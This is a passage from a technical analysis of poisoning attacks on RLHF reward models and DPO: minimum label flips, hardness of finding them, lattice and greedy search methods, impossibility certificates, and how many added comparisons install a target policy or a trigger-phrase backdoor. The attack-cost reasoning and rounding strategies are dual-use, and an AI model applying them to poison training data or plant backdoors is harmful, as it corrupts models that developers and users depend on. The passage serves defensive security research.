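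Kusaka and colleagues call their bounds tight, in the sense that the upper and lower bounds are equal for some changes. They also suggest that a developer who lets an untrusted annotator label $k$ comparisons should prepare for every reward whose lower bound is at most $k$. This is cautious, since $k$ flips may not be enough to install all of those rewards, but they cannot install any reward whose lower bound exceeds $k$.

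### Redundant data

If $N$ is no larger than $d$ and the feature differences are linearly independent, the equation in Theorem 1 has a single solution, and the attacker can't improve on the flips they started with. Each comparison beyond $d$ gives the attacker more freedom to replace a combination of flips with a smaller one. Preference datasets usually have many more comparisons than the model has features. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 features in its final layer, and a dataset the size of Olmo 3's has 63 times as many comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million comparisons, thousands of times the number of features in such models, although they did not hold the features fixed.

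This is why Kusaka and colleagues warn that redundancy reduces the number of flips an attack needs. The reduction is relative to a wasteful attack on the same data, so the best attack can still need many flips. If each of the four comparisons in the example is copied a thousand times, $N$ is 4,000 and $d$ is still 1. The wasteful attack now takes 3,000 flips. The best one takes 1,000, because the sum has to fall by 3,000 and no flip lowers it by more than 3. Although the data are far more redundant, the reduction is still two thirds, and the attacker still has to flip a quarter of the labels.

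More generally, if a developer collects more comparisons of the same kind and the target reward stays the same, the required shift in $Vp$ and the minimum number of flips both grow in proportion to $N$. In the linear setting, a larger dataset therefore protects against label flips, at least when the target affects all the data alike.

More data may not protect against a narrower target. Suppose the attacker wants to change the weight of one feature, and the two answers differ on that feature in only 2,000 of 260,000 comparisons. In all the others, the target reward and the clean reward make identical predictions, so the required shift comes entirely from those 2,000. Another million comparisons in which the answers don't differ on that feature would not raise the number of flips needed, as long as they left the clean reward unchanged. So even in this simple model, whether an attacker needs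 to flip a fixed share or a fixed number of labels depends on what the additional data contain.

### Richer features

Each feature adds one equation to the program, so adding features to a model restricts the attacker. Suppose two sets of fixed features can both express the target reward, and every row of the first set's matrix of feature differences is a linear combination of the second's rows. By Proposition 4, the minimum number of label flips under the first set is no greater than under the second.

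The attacker needs more flips if we add a second feature to the example on which only the fourth pair of answers differs, by 1. This feature might record whether the answer mentions a certain company. To train a weight of 0 on both features, the attacker must now lower the fourth label by exactly one half, since only that comparison involves the company. This supplies 1.5 of the required shift of 3 in length. The other 1.5 must come from the first three comparisons and takes 1.5 flips, so the minimum total rises from 1 flip to 2. If each comparison has only one label, the attacker can't reach this target exactly, because a label can't be half flipped.

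Kusaka and colleagues infer that more features make a model more robust to label flips. The proposition supports this only when the larger set of features contains the smaller one. The final layers of two different language models don't have this relationship, so a developer can't conclude that the model with the wider layer is safer. Adding features can also make new targets reachable, such as a backdoor whose trigger phrase the old features ignored, even though every earlier target takes at least as many flips as before.

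### What the synthetic experiments found

Kusaka and colleagues used Theorem 1 to build Poisoning Cost Minimization, a method that takes the output of any label flip attack and searches for an equivalent attack that flips fewer labels. It computes the feature differences, solves the program, rounds each entry of the solution to a share that the available number of labels can produce, and relabels the data to match. It doesn't require information about how the original attack chose its flips.

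They first tested it on synthetic data, with features drawn from a normal distribution and the first answer as the winner of every comparison. One attack flipped each label with probability 0.1. The other used Wang and colleagues' method to flip 10% of the labels, with the first feature representing answer length. They repeated each experiment on five random datasets.

The tool reduced the number of flips for both attacks once $N$ exceeded about $5d$. The saving grew linearly with the size of the dataset for random flips, and more slowly for Wang and colleagues' method. The minimised costs all lay between the lower bound of Theorem 2 and $\|u\|_1$, the cost that the projection would have if it were a valid attack. $\|u\|_1$ was 3 to 4 times the lower bound. Kusaka and colleagues point out that Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee $\|u\|_1$ as an upper bound, and it is very unlikely to do so on these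 data because all the clean labels are already 1. Any positive entry in $u$ therefore pushes a label out of range, and a random projection has many positive entries.

A rough calculation explains both figures for random flips. The effects of $k$ random flips largely cancel, and the projection leaves only a fraction $d/N$ of the squared length of $q-p$, spread over all $N$ comparisons like random noise. A typical entry of $u$ is therefore about $\sqrt{kd}/N$ in size, and the absolute values sum to roughly $0.8\sqrt{kd}$. This is less than $k$ when $k$ exceeds about $0.64d$, or when $N$ exceeds about $6.4d$ at a 10% flip rate. The true minimum is lower than $\|u\|_1$, so savings should start at a somewhat smaller $N$, as they did. The largest of many thousands of such entries is about four times the typical one, so the lower bound is about $\sqrt{kd}/4$, a factor of 3.2 below the projection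 term.

If this account is right, the threshold of $5d$ would change with the flip rate, and also for an attack whose flips already push in a common direction. This probably explains why the tool saved less on Wang and colleagues' flips, which nearly all serve one purpose. Random flips are the most wasteful starting point possible, and few attackers would want to install the reward they produce.

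The clean labels in these experiments are also unrealistic, since they don't depend on the features. For labels like these, Candès and Sur confirm an older result that, in large datasets, finite best weights almost certainly exist when $N$ is above $2d$ and almost certainly don't when it is below. The savings therefore appear in a range where training has a well-defined end point. When the labels do depend on the features, as real preferences should, finite weights require even more data. The experiments are a sound check on the algebra, but they don't measure how much an attacker would save on real preferences. Kusaka and colleagues also ran the tool on language models trained in full, where the fixed-feature theorems don't apply.

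### How much depends on the idealisations

The program assumes that the attacker can set the share of labels on each comparison to any value between 0 and 1. Most preference datasets have too few labels per comparison to allow this. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on a method for training reward models, uses a dataset with four labels per comparison but keeps only one, chosen at random, to imitate how developers typically collect data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with three to five labellers per comparison and another in which most comparisons originally had only one.

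The lower bound still holds, because whole flips are a special case of fractional changes. The upper bound and the tool's output are less certain. But if the clean labels are all 0 or 1, some optimal solution has at most $d$ fractional labels, because $d$ equations can force at most $d$ labels to lie strictly between 0 and 1. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's and the 4,096 features of LLaMA-2 7B, that is at most 1.6% of the labels, which isn't negligible compared with an attack on 5% of them.

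A result from Yang and colleagues suggests that rounding does limited damage. They prove that if poisoned labels miss the required shift in the slope of a log-linear DPO loss by a small amount, the trained weights miss the target by at most that amount divided by the curvature of the loss. With features of length at most 1, rounding $d$ labels changes $Vp$ by at most $d$, however large the dataset is, while the curvature usually grows as comparisons are added. This fits the results of Kusaka and colleagues, who compared the predictions of reward models trained on the original attack and on its lower-cost version, and divided the average difference by the average effect of the original attack. Even with one label per comparison, the ratio was around 0.1 in sufficiently large datasets. Using more labels per comparison lowered the ratio and hardly changed the cost.

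Collecting several labels per comparison can hinder the attacker in a way that the program does not model. If four annotators label each comparison and only one is malicious, that person can lower each share by at most a quarter. In the example, the sum could then fall by at most 1.5, half of what the attacker needs, so the attacker could not reach the target.

Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the victim minimises the loss averaged over the randomness in the labels. This assumption doesn't matter for an attacker who edits the finished file, because the labels are already fixed, but an annotator who must decide before the honest labels arrive has to guess the rest of $Vp$. For 260,000 single labels and feature differences of length 1, the error in that guess has a standard deviation of at most 255 in any direction, about the effect of 255 flips. An error of that size would hardly affect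 an attack with 13,000 flips, but it could ruin one with 300.

The attacker's knowledge of the features matters more. Suppose the attacker in the example believes that the fourth length difference is 3, but the victim's features put it at 1. After the single flip, the reward still favours the longer answer in each pair with a probability of 75%. After the original three flips, that probability would have been 25%. The single-flip attack relies on one comparison having the effect of three, so it fails when the attacker is wrong about that comparison. Guessing the features is at least feasible when the victim starts from a public model, as Liu and colleagues did with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Small errors in the guessed features should also do little harm to the attack, by the same argument as for rounding.

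These three assumptions mostly favour the attacker, so a lower bound derived under them is safe for a defender to use. But requiring the attacker to match the target reward exactly can overstate the number of flips needed, because a real attacker who wants longer answers or more praise for a company could use many different rewards. In the enlarged example with 4,000 comparisons, bringing the weight to exactly 0 takes 1,000 flips, but 560 flips bring it down to 0.5, at which an answer that is one unit longer is preferred only 62% of the time. A developer who assumed that disabling the reward takes 1,000 flips would be badly wrong. They would need the smallest number of flips over all the rewards they consider harmful, and the theorems bound that number for only one reward at a time.

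## How hard is it to find the cheapest flips, and when is an attack impossible?

Kusaka and colleagues' program lets an attacker change a label by a fraction, but an attacker who edits a finished dataset with one label per comparison can only make whole flips. Yang and colleagues study whole flips in their ICML 2026 paper on attacking DPO. They reach the same equation from the slope of the loss, without citing Kusaka and colleagues. They then ask how hard it is to solve with whole flips, and how many flips any solution must contain.

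### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

In log-linear DPO, the loss on comparison $i$ is $-\log\sigma(m_i)$, where

$$m_i = o_i\,\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot v_i$$

is positive when the policy agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. The gradient of this loss is $-\sigma(-m_i)\,o_i\beta v_i$. Flipping the label reverses the sign of $o_i$ and therefore of $m_i$, so the gradient becomes $\sigma(m_i)\,o_i\beta v_i$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by

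$$f_i = o_i\,\beta\,v_i .$$

The change caused by flipping a label does not depend on the current parameters $\theta$. If the policy agrees strongly with a label, say with $m_i=3$, the original label pushes the parameters with 5% of the length of $f_i$, and the flipped label pushes them the other way with 95%. If the policy disagrees equally strongly, the percentages swap. The change is always the whole of $f_i$, so an attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. The same identity holds for a linear reward model in RLHF, without the factor of beta, and Yang and colleagues later built their trimming defences on it.

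With a small penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ on large changes, training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero. To make training end at a target $\theta^\dagger$, the flips must cancel the gradient that the clean loss has at that point. If $A$ is the set of flipped comparisons, the condition is

$$\sum_{i\in A} f_i = t, \qquad t = -\nabla L(\theta^\dagger).$$

Apart from the penalty, the required shift $t$ equals $\sum_i q_i f_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability that the target policy gives to the opposite of label $i$. An attacker who could flip each label by the fraction $q_i$ would reach the target exactly. With whole flips, the attacker must instead find a set of the vectors $f_i$ that adds up to the same total.

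In real data, an attacker can easily find some ways to use fewer flips. Suppose a prompt has three answers and the dataset records that $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$. The flip vector of the last comparison is the sum of the other two, so flipping that one label has exactly the same effect on training as flipping both of the others.

### Why the exact problem is hard

With a single feature, the attacker faces the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a required total. For example, suppose the first answer wins four comparisons with feature differences 2, 3, 7 and 11, beta is 1 and there is no penalty. To train a parameter about 0.056 below the reference value, the attacker needs a shift of 14. Of the sixteen possible sets of flips, only flipping the comparisons with differences 3 and 11 gives that total, though flipping those with 2 and 11 comes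 close at 13.

Checking a proposed set takes one addition, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added comparison. Subset sum is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in late November 2026 according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

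Yang and colleagues state that the attack problem is NP-hard but give no proof. A short proof needs only one feature. Given any list of whole numbers and any total, we can create one comparison for each number, with that number as its feature difference. The gradient of the penalised loss takes every value as the target parameter varies, so for some target, the feature differences of the flipped comparisons must add up to exactly the chosen total. A fast method for finding label flip attacks would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

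However, the one-feature case is not very hard in practice. If the differences have only a few decimal places, a program can go through the comparisons one by one and keep a table of the fewest flips that produce each total. With $d$ features, the table needs an entry for every combination of $d$ totals, which is impractical for more than a handful of features. With many features, the problem stays hard even if every entry of every flip vector is 0 or 1, because it includes the exact cover problem of choosing sets that together contain each item exactly once.

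The problem is hard because the attacker must hit a total exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyses an attacker who only wants one class's score to overtake another's on a given input. Each flip reduces the gap between the scores by a known amount, so the attacker can achieve this with the fewest flips by starting with the labels that reduce the gap most and stopping once the order changes. In the example, an attacker who wanted a total of at least 14 could likewise flip 11 and then 7 without any search.

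### A lower bound from the length of the shift

If no feature vector is longer than 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, and no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. A total of length $\|t\|$ therefore takes at least

$$\frac{\|t\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. If the attacker accepts a total that misses by up to $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $(\|t\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. This is Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3.4. It is exact only if the attacker can find enough flips at full strength that all point in the required direction.

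The divisor depends on how the features are scaled, and a developer who forgets this could overestimate the number of flips an attacker needs. In Yang and colleagues' own test on real preferences, beta was 1 and the longest flip vector had a length of about 3.47, which is above the limit of 2, so the safe divisor for those data is about 3.47.

Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller beta weakens each flip, so the attacker may need more flips to cancel a given gradient. But for a given target policy, the required shift also depends on beta. In the four-comparison example, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 with the same target parameter reduces the required total of the flipped feature differences from 14 to about 11.8. The weaker pull towards the reference makes this target slightly easier to reach, which fits Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that DPO was easier to poison when beta was small.

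### Two certificates of impossibility

Flips that point in different directions produce a smaller combined shift than flips of the same size that point in the same direction, and Yang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 uses this to rule out more attacks. If either of the theorem's two conditions holds, no set of $K$ or fewer flips comes within $\varepsilon$ of the required shift.

Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors. Its spectral norm $\|F\|_2$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any list of coefficients. A list with $K$ ones and otherwise zeros has length $\sqrt K$, so $K$ flips can produce a total no longer than $\sqrt K\,\|F\|_2$. The attack is impossible if

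$$\|t\|-\varepsilon > \sqrt K\,\|F\|_2 .$$

The other condition uses the length $B$ of the longest flip vector and the coherence $\mu$, which is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two flip vectors. If all of them are at right angles, $\mu$ is 0. If two are parallel, it is 1. Expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors gives at most $K$ terms of size $B^2$ and at most $K(K-1)$ cross terms of size $\mu B^2$. The attack is therefore also impossible if

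$$(\|t\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose there are three features and the flip vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An attacker needs a shift of (1, 1, 1), whose length is about 1.73. Dividing that length by the length of the longest flip vector shows only that one flip is too few. Here $\mu$ is 0 and both $B$ and $\|F\|_2$ are 1, so one certificate rules out two flips because 3 is greater than 2, and the other does because 1.73 is greater than $\sqrt2$. Three flips succeed, so the certificates give the exact minimum in this case.

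If the required shift is (1.5, 0.5, 0) instead, its squared length is 2.5. Both certificates again rule out two flips, and neither rules out three. No set of flips can produce this shift, because their total in the first coordinate is always 0 or 1. So a budget that neither certificate rules out may still be too small, and the attack may be impossible at any budget.

The certificates can become much weaker on large datasets because coherence depends on the most similar pair of flip vectors. Two nearly identical comparisons bring it close to 1, and the second condition then reduces to the simple length bound. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.807 among 401 randomly chosen comparisons. At that value, the limit on the total from ten flips is $9.1B$, compared with $10B$ if they were all parallel. Among 401 comparisons selected to be dissimilar, the coherence was 0.263, which lowers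 the limit to $5.8B$.

The spectral certificate depends on how evenly the flip vectors cover the features. With 260,000 flip vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions and a required shift of length 1,000, the length bound shows that an attack needs at least 1,000 flips. If the vectors cover all directions equally, the spectral norm is about 8 and the certificate raises this minimum to about 15,700. But if a single direction accounts for a tenth of their total squared length, the spectral norm is at least 161, and the certificate's lower bound is at most 39 flips.

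A developer also has to choose $\varepsilon$ carefully, because it measures a miss in the gradient, whereas an attacker wants a policy close to the target. To rule out every trained parameter within a distance $\eta$ of the target, the developer needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\eta$ times the greatest curvature of the loss. In the four-comparison example, that curvature is about 46, so ruling out parameters within 0.03 of the target requires an $\varepsilon$ of nearly 1.4. At that $\varepsilon$, a total of 13 already counts as a success.

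### What the lattice and greedy methods guarantee

Yang and colleagues offer two ways to search for an attack. One is a lattice method, which uses tools for finding whole-number combinations of vectors that land near a given point. It looks for the combination with the lowest score, where the score is the squared distance from that point plus $M^2$ times the number of flips. If $M$ is small enough that every set with too few flips misses the point by a sufficient margin, the set of flips with the lowest score is the exact attack with the fewest flips. If $M$ is large enough, the lowest-scoring combination of non-negative whole numbers flips no label more than once, as a real attack requires. No single value of $M$ suits every dataset, and if $M$ is very large, flipping nothing gets the lowest score.

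These guarantees apply to the best possible combination, which the method may not find. In the worst case, its result can be further from the target than the best combination by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and Yang and colleagues' settings, that factor is about 240 million. The method usually does far better, but this is not guaranteed.

The much simpler greedy method flips the label whose vector is best aligned with the part of the shift still missing, subtracts that vector, and repeats. Suppose an attack with $K^*$ flips exists and all flip vectors have the same length. If the coherence is below $1/(2K^*-1)$, the greedy method picks a correct label at every step and finds the whole attack in $K^*$ steps. Vectors of unequal length make the condition stricter. When the condition doesn't hold, the method can go badly wrong, partly because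 it ignores the sign when measuring alignment and can select a flip that pushes in the opposite direction.

The condition is hard to meet even for small attacks. For ten flips, the coherence must be below about 0.053, far below its value in either set of 401 comparisons. Yang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee covers one flip in the random set and two in the dissimilar set.

### Tests on the Stanford Human Preferences data

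Yang and colleagues tried both methods on real comparisons. They turned each prompt and answer into 768 features using DistilBERT, an older and fairly small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They tested the lattice method on 50 comparisons with 7 flips, and the greedy method on 401 comparisons with 10 flips and a budget of 15.

Each trial began with a random selection of flips. The sum of their vectors was the required shift, and the test was whether the method could recover the selected flips. An attack of known size therefore existed in every trial, whereas an attacker who starts from a desired policy can't be sure in advance that an attack exists or how many flips it would take.

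The lattice method recovered the flips almost perfectly when $M$ was below the theoretical threshold of about 1.32, and recovery fell quickly above it. The greedy method did well on the dissimilar comparisons, often getting close to the required shift after about ten steps, but made more mistakes on the random ones. When Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the same problem with 50 comparisons, both found all 7 flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds.

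Yang and colleagues also retrained the policy with the recovered flips. It came within 0.012 of the policy trained with the planted flips, while the clean and poisoned policies differed by 0.224. The 0.012 distance is weak evidence that the search succeeded, because it hardly changed at values of $M$ where the lattice method no longer found the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training comparisons, which lets different sets of flips produce similar policies.

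A more serious limitation is that both tests have fewer comparisons than features, so the equation normally has a single solution. Standard linear algebra finds that solution almost instantly, and its entries equal to 1 are the planted flips. The synthetic tests also normally have a single solution, since one uses 20 comparisons with 64 features and the other uses 200 of each. The experiments check the theorems about the two methods, but they omit the hard case, where comparisons outnumber features and many combinations give the same total.

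The later paper by Yang and colleagues includes a more realistic test, with 160,000 comparisons, 384 features and a target that does not come from planted flips. The greedy method flipped 48,000 labels, or 30% of the data, and even that many may not be enough to reach the full target. The recovery guarantee can't apply here because it requires the flip vectors to be almost exactly perpendicular to one another, which is impossible for 160,000 vectors in 384 dimensions.

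### Does the hardness protect anyone?

NP-hardness is a weak defence because it only rules out an efficient way to find the exact attack with the fewest flips on every dataset, assuming P ≠ NP. Most attackers would settle for a few extra flips and a policy very close to the one they wanted. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, they can find such an attack efficiently. The following argument combines the approaches of Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues, though neither group makes it.

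In Kusaka and colleagues' linear program, the attacker can flip a fraction $x_i$ of each label and minimises $\sum x_i$ subject to $Fx=t$ and $0\le x_i\le1$. If the program has a solution, it has an optimal solution with at most $d$ fractional flips to round, where $d$ is the number of equations in $Fx=t$.

The attacker can round them at random, flipping each with a probability equal to its fraction. The total is then right on average, and the errors partly cancel. The expected squared miss is

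$$\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)\,\|f_i\|^2 \;\le\; d\cdot\tfrac14\cdot(2\beta)^2 = d\beta^2 ,$$

so some rounding misses by at most $\beta\sqrt d$. For 4,096 features this is $64\beta$, the effect of only 32 flips at full strength. A few random attempts should produce a rounding that misses by at most $1.5\beta\sqrt d$ and uses at most $\sqrt d$ more flips than the fractional optimum, since each attempt has at least a one-in-three chance of doing so.

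This miss matters less as the dataset grows, because the curvature of the loss grows with it. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's and 4,096 features, the miss changes the log-odds of a typical comparison by roughly 0.04, enough to turn a 50% preference into 51%. This estimate assumes that the fractional labels are typical of the data.

The four-comparison example shows how rounding matters less as the dataset grows. For a total of 14, the fractional solution flips the label with difference 11 and three sevenths of the label with difference 7. Rounding that fraction misses the total by 3 or 4, which is a large error relative to 14. With a thousand copies of each comparison, the required total is 14,000, and the fractional solution flips all the labels with difference 11 and 428.57 of those with difference 7. Dropping the last fraction still leaves the total short by 4, but this changes the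 trained parameter by less than 0.0001. An exact attack is also easy to find now, because flipping two labels with difference 2 makes up the shortfall. That attack takes 1,430 flips, compared with the fractional optimum of 1,428.57.

Rounding errors can still matter when the target depends on a rare feature. If only 20 comparisons involve a trigger phrase, one wrongly rounded label among them could noticeably change the weight on that phrase. But 20 labels have only about a million combinations, so the attacker could try them all and adjust the rest of the data afterwards. The hardness is most likely to matter when $N$ is only moderately larger than $d$, where linear algebra no longer gives a unique answer but rounding errors are not yet negligible.

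A defender can also avoid solving the hard problem, because the fractional optimum is a lower bound on the number of flips in any exact attack. It is at least as high as the bounds from Theorems 3.4 and 5.4, because the inequalities behind those bounds still hold when the coefficients are fractions between 0 and 1. To allow a miss of up to $\varepsilon$, the defender can replace $Fx=t$ with $\|Fx-t\|\le\varepsilon$, and the problem stays convex. The length bound is quicker to compute, but computing the coherence of 260,000 comparisons requires checking 34 billion pairs. A developer who can solve the convex program has little reason to rely on the certificates.

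## How many poisoned comparisons must be added, and is DPO harder to steer than RLHF?

An attacker who can add comparisons has more freedom than one who can only flip labels, because they can write a comparison that pushes the weights in whatever direction they need. Nika and colleagues study how many comparisons an attacker must add to install a target policy in RLHF and in DPO. For most targets, the number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, but it doesn't for backdoors on prompts that are rare in the clean data. Yang and colleagues later cited Nika and colleagues' work as showing proportional growth, but the theorems they cite don't prove it.

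### The attacker's problem

The victim has $N$ clean comparisons. The attacker, who knows the clean data, the features and the training method, adds $K$ more, and the victim trains on all of them. The RLHF loss includes a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the reward weights, and the DPO loss includes a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ on departures from the reference policy. The attacker wants the smallest $K$ that brings the trained policy within a set tolerance of the target. Nika and colleagues allow for tasks with many steps, in which a discount factor gamma reduces the weight of later steps. For single answers to prompts, gamma is 0.

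Their assumption that the attacker can find two answers with any feature difference conflicts with the limit of 1 on the length of feature vectors, since two such vectors can't differ by more than 2. Restrictions like this can make an attack much less effective. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) added poisoned images to a standard set of handwritten digits. The poisoned images equalled 3% of the clean data and reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression model by 23 percentage points. When they clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, accuracy fell by only 11 points.

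The attacks in the RLHF proofs also consist of many copies of one comparison, which a developer could remove by deleting duplicates. An attacker could probably avoid this by varying the wording while keeping the features roughly the same.

### Starting from an empty dataset

The simplest case has no clean data, so the attacker writes the whole dataset. Suppose they want the reward weights $w^\dagger$, and let $v_i$ be the feature difference of an added comparison, with the labelled winner first. Training ends at $w^\dagger$ if the comparisons push exactly as hard as the penalty pulls back:

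$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma(-w^\dagger\cdot v_i)\,v_i=\lambda w^\dagger .$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $w^\dagger$, and writing $t_i=w^\dagger\cdot v_i$ for the margin by which the target reward favours the winner, gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}=\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2 .$$

No term on the left can exceed $\xi\approx0.2785$. A comparison contributes little if its margin is small, because the two answers hardly differ in the relevant direction, or if its margin is large, because the model already strongly favours the labelled winner. The term is largest at a margin of about 1.28, where the model gives the labelled winner a 78% chance. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2/\xi$ comparisons, and can succeed with that number, rounded up, by repeating one suitable comparison. Nika and colleagues take this result from a 2016 paper by Ji Liu and Xiaojin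 Zhu on teaching linear models.

With $\lambda=1$ and a target reward of length 2, the formula gives $4/0.2785\approx14.4$, so 15 comparisons suffice. Each has a feature difference of length 0.49 in the direction of the target.

For DPO, the distance from the reference policy, $\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|$, replaces the length of the reward. At a distance of 2, Theorem 5.3 gives 16 comparisons if the attacker must hit the target exactly. Its construction works in pairs, so the formula always gives an even number. The argument above also applies to log-linear DPO and shows that 15 are enough if beta isn't too small. If beta is 0.1, the best margin would require feature differences longer than the maximum of 2. With differences of length 2, the attacker needs 25 comparisons.

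RLHF with no pull towards the reference policy is even easier to poison from scratch. The trained policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, so only how the reward ranks the answers matters. A single comparison is enough if its feature difference, used as a reward, ranks the attacker's preferred answer first for every prompt.

### What the bounds give when there is clean data

Clean comparisons resist the attack. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target, including the penalty. The added comparisons must now satisfy

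$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma(-w^\dagger\cdot v_i)\,v_i=g .$$

Each clean comparison contributes at most 2 to the length of $g$, so $g$ is no longer than $2N+\lambda\|w^\dagger\|$. This leads to Corollary 4.2, an upper bound for regularised RLHF, where beta is above zero:

$$K\le\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2+2N\|w^\dagger\|}{\xi}\right\rceil .$$

With 10,000 clean comparisons and the same target as before, the bound is about 144,000 poisoned comparisons. An attacker would need this many if every clean comparison opposed the target as strongly as possible, so most attacks should need fewer.

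In a one-feature example, reversing a preference takes about seven times as many added comparisons as label flips. Suppose that in each of 10,000 clean comparisons the first answer scores 1 higher on the feature, and that annotators prefer it 88% of the time. Clean training then gives a weight of about 2. To reverse the preference exactly, an attacker needs a weight of −2 and has to cancel a gradient of length 7,618. Each added comparison can reduce that length by at most 0.139, so the attack takes about 54,700 of them. It would take about 7,600 label flips, because a flip always shifts the gradient by the whole flip vector, whereas an added comparison has less effect the more the target policy agrees with it.

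An attacker who only wants the model to stop favouring the feature can aim for a weight of 0, which takes 3,808 added comparisons. If RLHF has no pull towards the reference policy, even a very slightly negative weight would completely reverse its behaviour, and this takes almost the same number of comparisons.

Theorem 4.1 covers this unregularised case in general. The attacker names one answer for each prompt and wants its reward to beat every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$. With $S$ prompts and $A$ answers to each, the bound is

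$$K\le\left\lceil\frac{2N+\lambda}{\xi}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2SA}{s^2}+\|\bar w\|\,\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{SA}}{s}\right)\right\rceil ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the clean reward and $s$ measures how well the differences between the target's answers and the alternatives cover the weakest direction in feature space. The number of possible answers is astronomical for a language model, but $s$ can grow along with it, so the bound need not explode.

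The formula is more reliable for scaling than for exact numbers. Its proof sets every margin to exactly $\varepsilon$, which is usually impossible when there are more alternatives than features. The theorem also places the added feature differences along the target reward, but the proof places them along $g$, and only the proof's version works in general. That version can require feature differences longer than 2 if $g$ is nearly at right angles to the target. Corollary 4.2 is loose enough to avoid this problem for the target used here.

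The corresponding upper bound for DPO, Theorem 5.1, is looser. If beta is 1 and the reference parameters are all zero, the DPO loss is the same function as the RLHF reward loss, so the one-feature attack again takes 54,700 comparisons, while Theorem 5.1 gives an upper bound of about 862,000.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Theorem 5.2 gives

$$K\ge2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-N ,$$

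where $\varepsilon'$ reflects the attacker's tolerance. The proof observes that the clean and added comparisons together form a dataset that trains the target, so together they must number at least as many as an attack from scratch. It then subtracts the clean ones. In effect, it counts every clean comparison as if the attacker had written it.

For a distance of 2 and 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound is at most 16 − 10,000 = −9,984, which is useless. It becomes positive only when the distance exceeds about 53. The bound also needs a limit on the size of the parameters, because $\varepsilon'$ depends on how fast the policy changes as its parameters change. The proof treats the smallest rate of change as a positive constant, but that rate approaches zero as a log-linear policy becomes certain of its answers.

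### Why the cost normally grows with the clean data

Yang and colleagues write that the attacker needs many poisoned pairs, "with size scaling linearly with the original dataset". The bounds that grow linearly are upper bounds, so they don't rule out an attack that needs far fewer pairs. The only lower bound falls by one with every clean comparison, so it can't support the claim either.

The missing step is short, although Nika and colleagues don't include it. In log-linear DPO, an added comparison contributes $\sigma(-m)\,\beta v$ to the push on the parameters, where $m$ is the margin by which the policy favours the labelled winner. Since $v$ is no longer than 2 and $\sigma(-m)$ is less than 1, each added comparison moves the gradient by less than $2\beta$. To reach the target exactly, the attacker therefore needs

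$$K>\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}.$$

This is the counterpart of Yang and colleagues' bound for label flips. For a linear reward model the divisor is 2.

As with label flips, the gradient that the attacker must cancel grows in proportion to $N$ as the developer collects more comparisons of the same kind. The exception is when the average gradient at the target is zero, which happens only if the target is essentially the policy that the clean data already support. For any other fixed target, the minimum number of added comparisons grows at least in proportion to $N$, and the upper bounds show that it grows no faster, so the citation is right in this sense.

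In the one-feature example, this argument shows that the attacker needs more than 3,809 additions, but the true minimum is 54,700. Lu and colleagues had already proved a sharper bound for logistic regression, where the attacker needs at least $(w^\dagger\cdot g)/\xi$ additions, whatever they contain. This bound uses the same dot product as the calculation from scratch and is exact with one feature. It holds for any fixed feature map, so it covers linear reward models, and substituting $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for $w$ extends it to log-linear DPO. If $w^\dagger\cdot g$ is zero or negative, the bound gives no information, but the bound based on the length of $g$ still applies. A developer can compute both and use the higher one.

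Both bounds concern one exact target, but an attacker may do plenty of damage without reaching it. For the digits, Lu and colleagues chose a target model 71 points less accurate than the clean model. Their proven threshold for reaching it is roughly 0.3 poisoned images per clean image. The attack with 3% poison was therefore far too small to produce that model, but it still lowered accuracy by 23 points.

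### Targets on rare prompts

The growth argument fails if the target differs from the clean policy only where there are few clean comparisons. Suppose one feature is nonzero only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase and the answer is harmful. (A feature that recorded only the trigger would have the same value for both answers, so it would cancel out of the feature difference.) The attacker wants to change the weight on this feature from 0 to 2 and leave the other weights unchanged.

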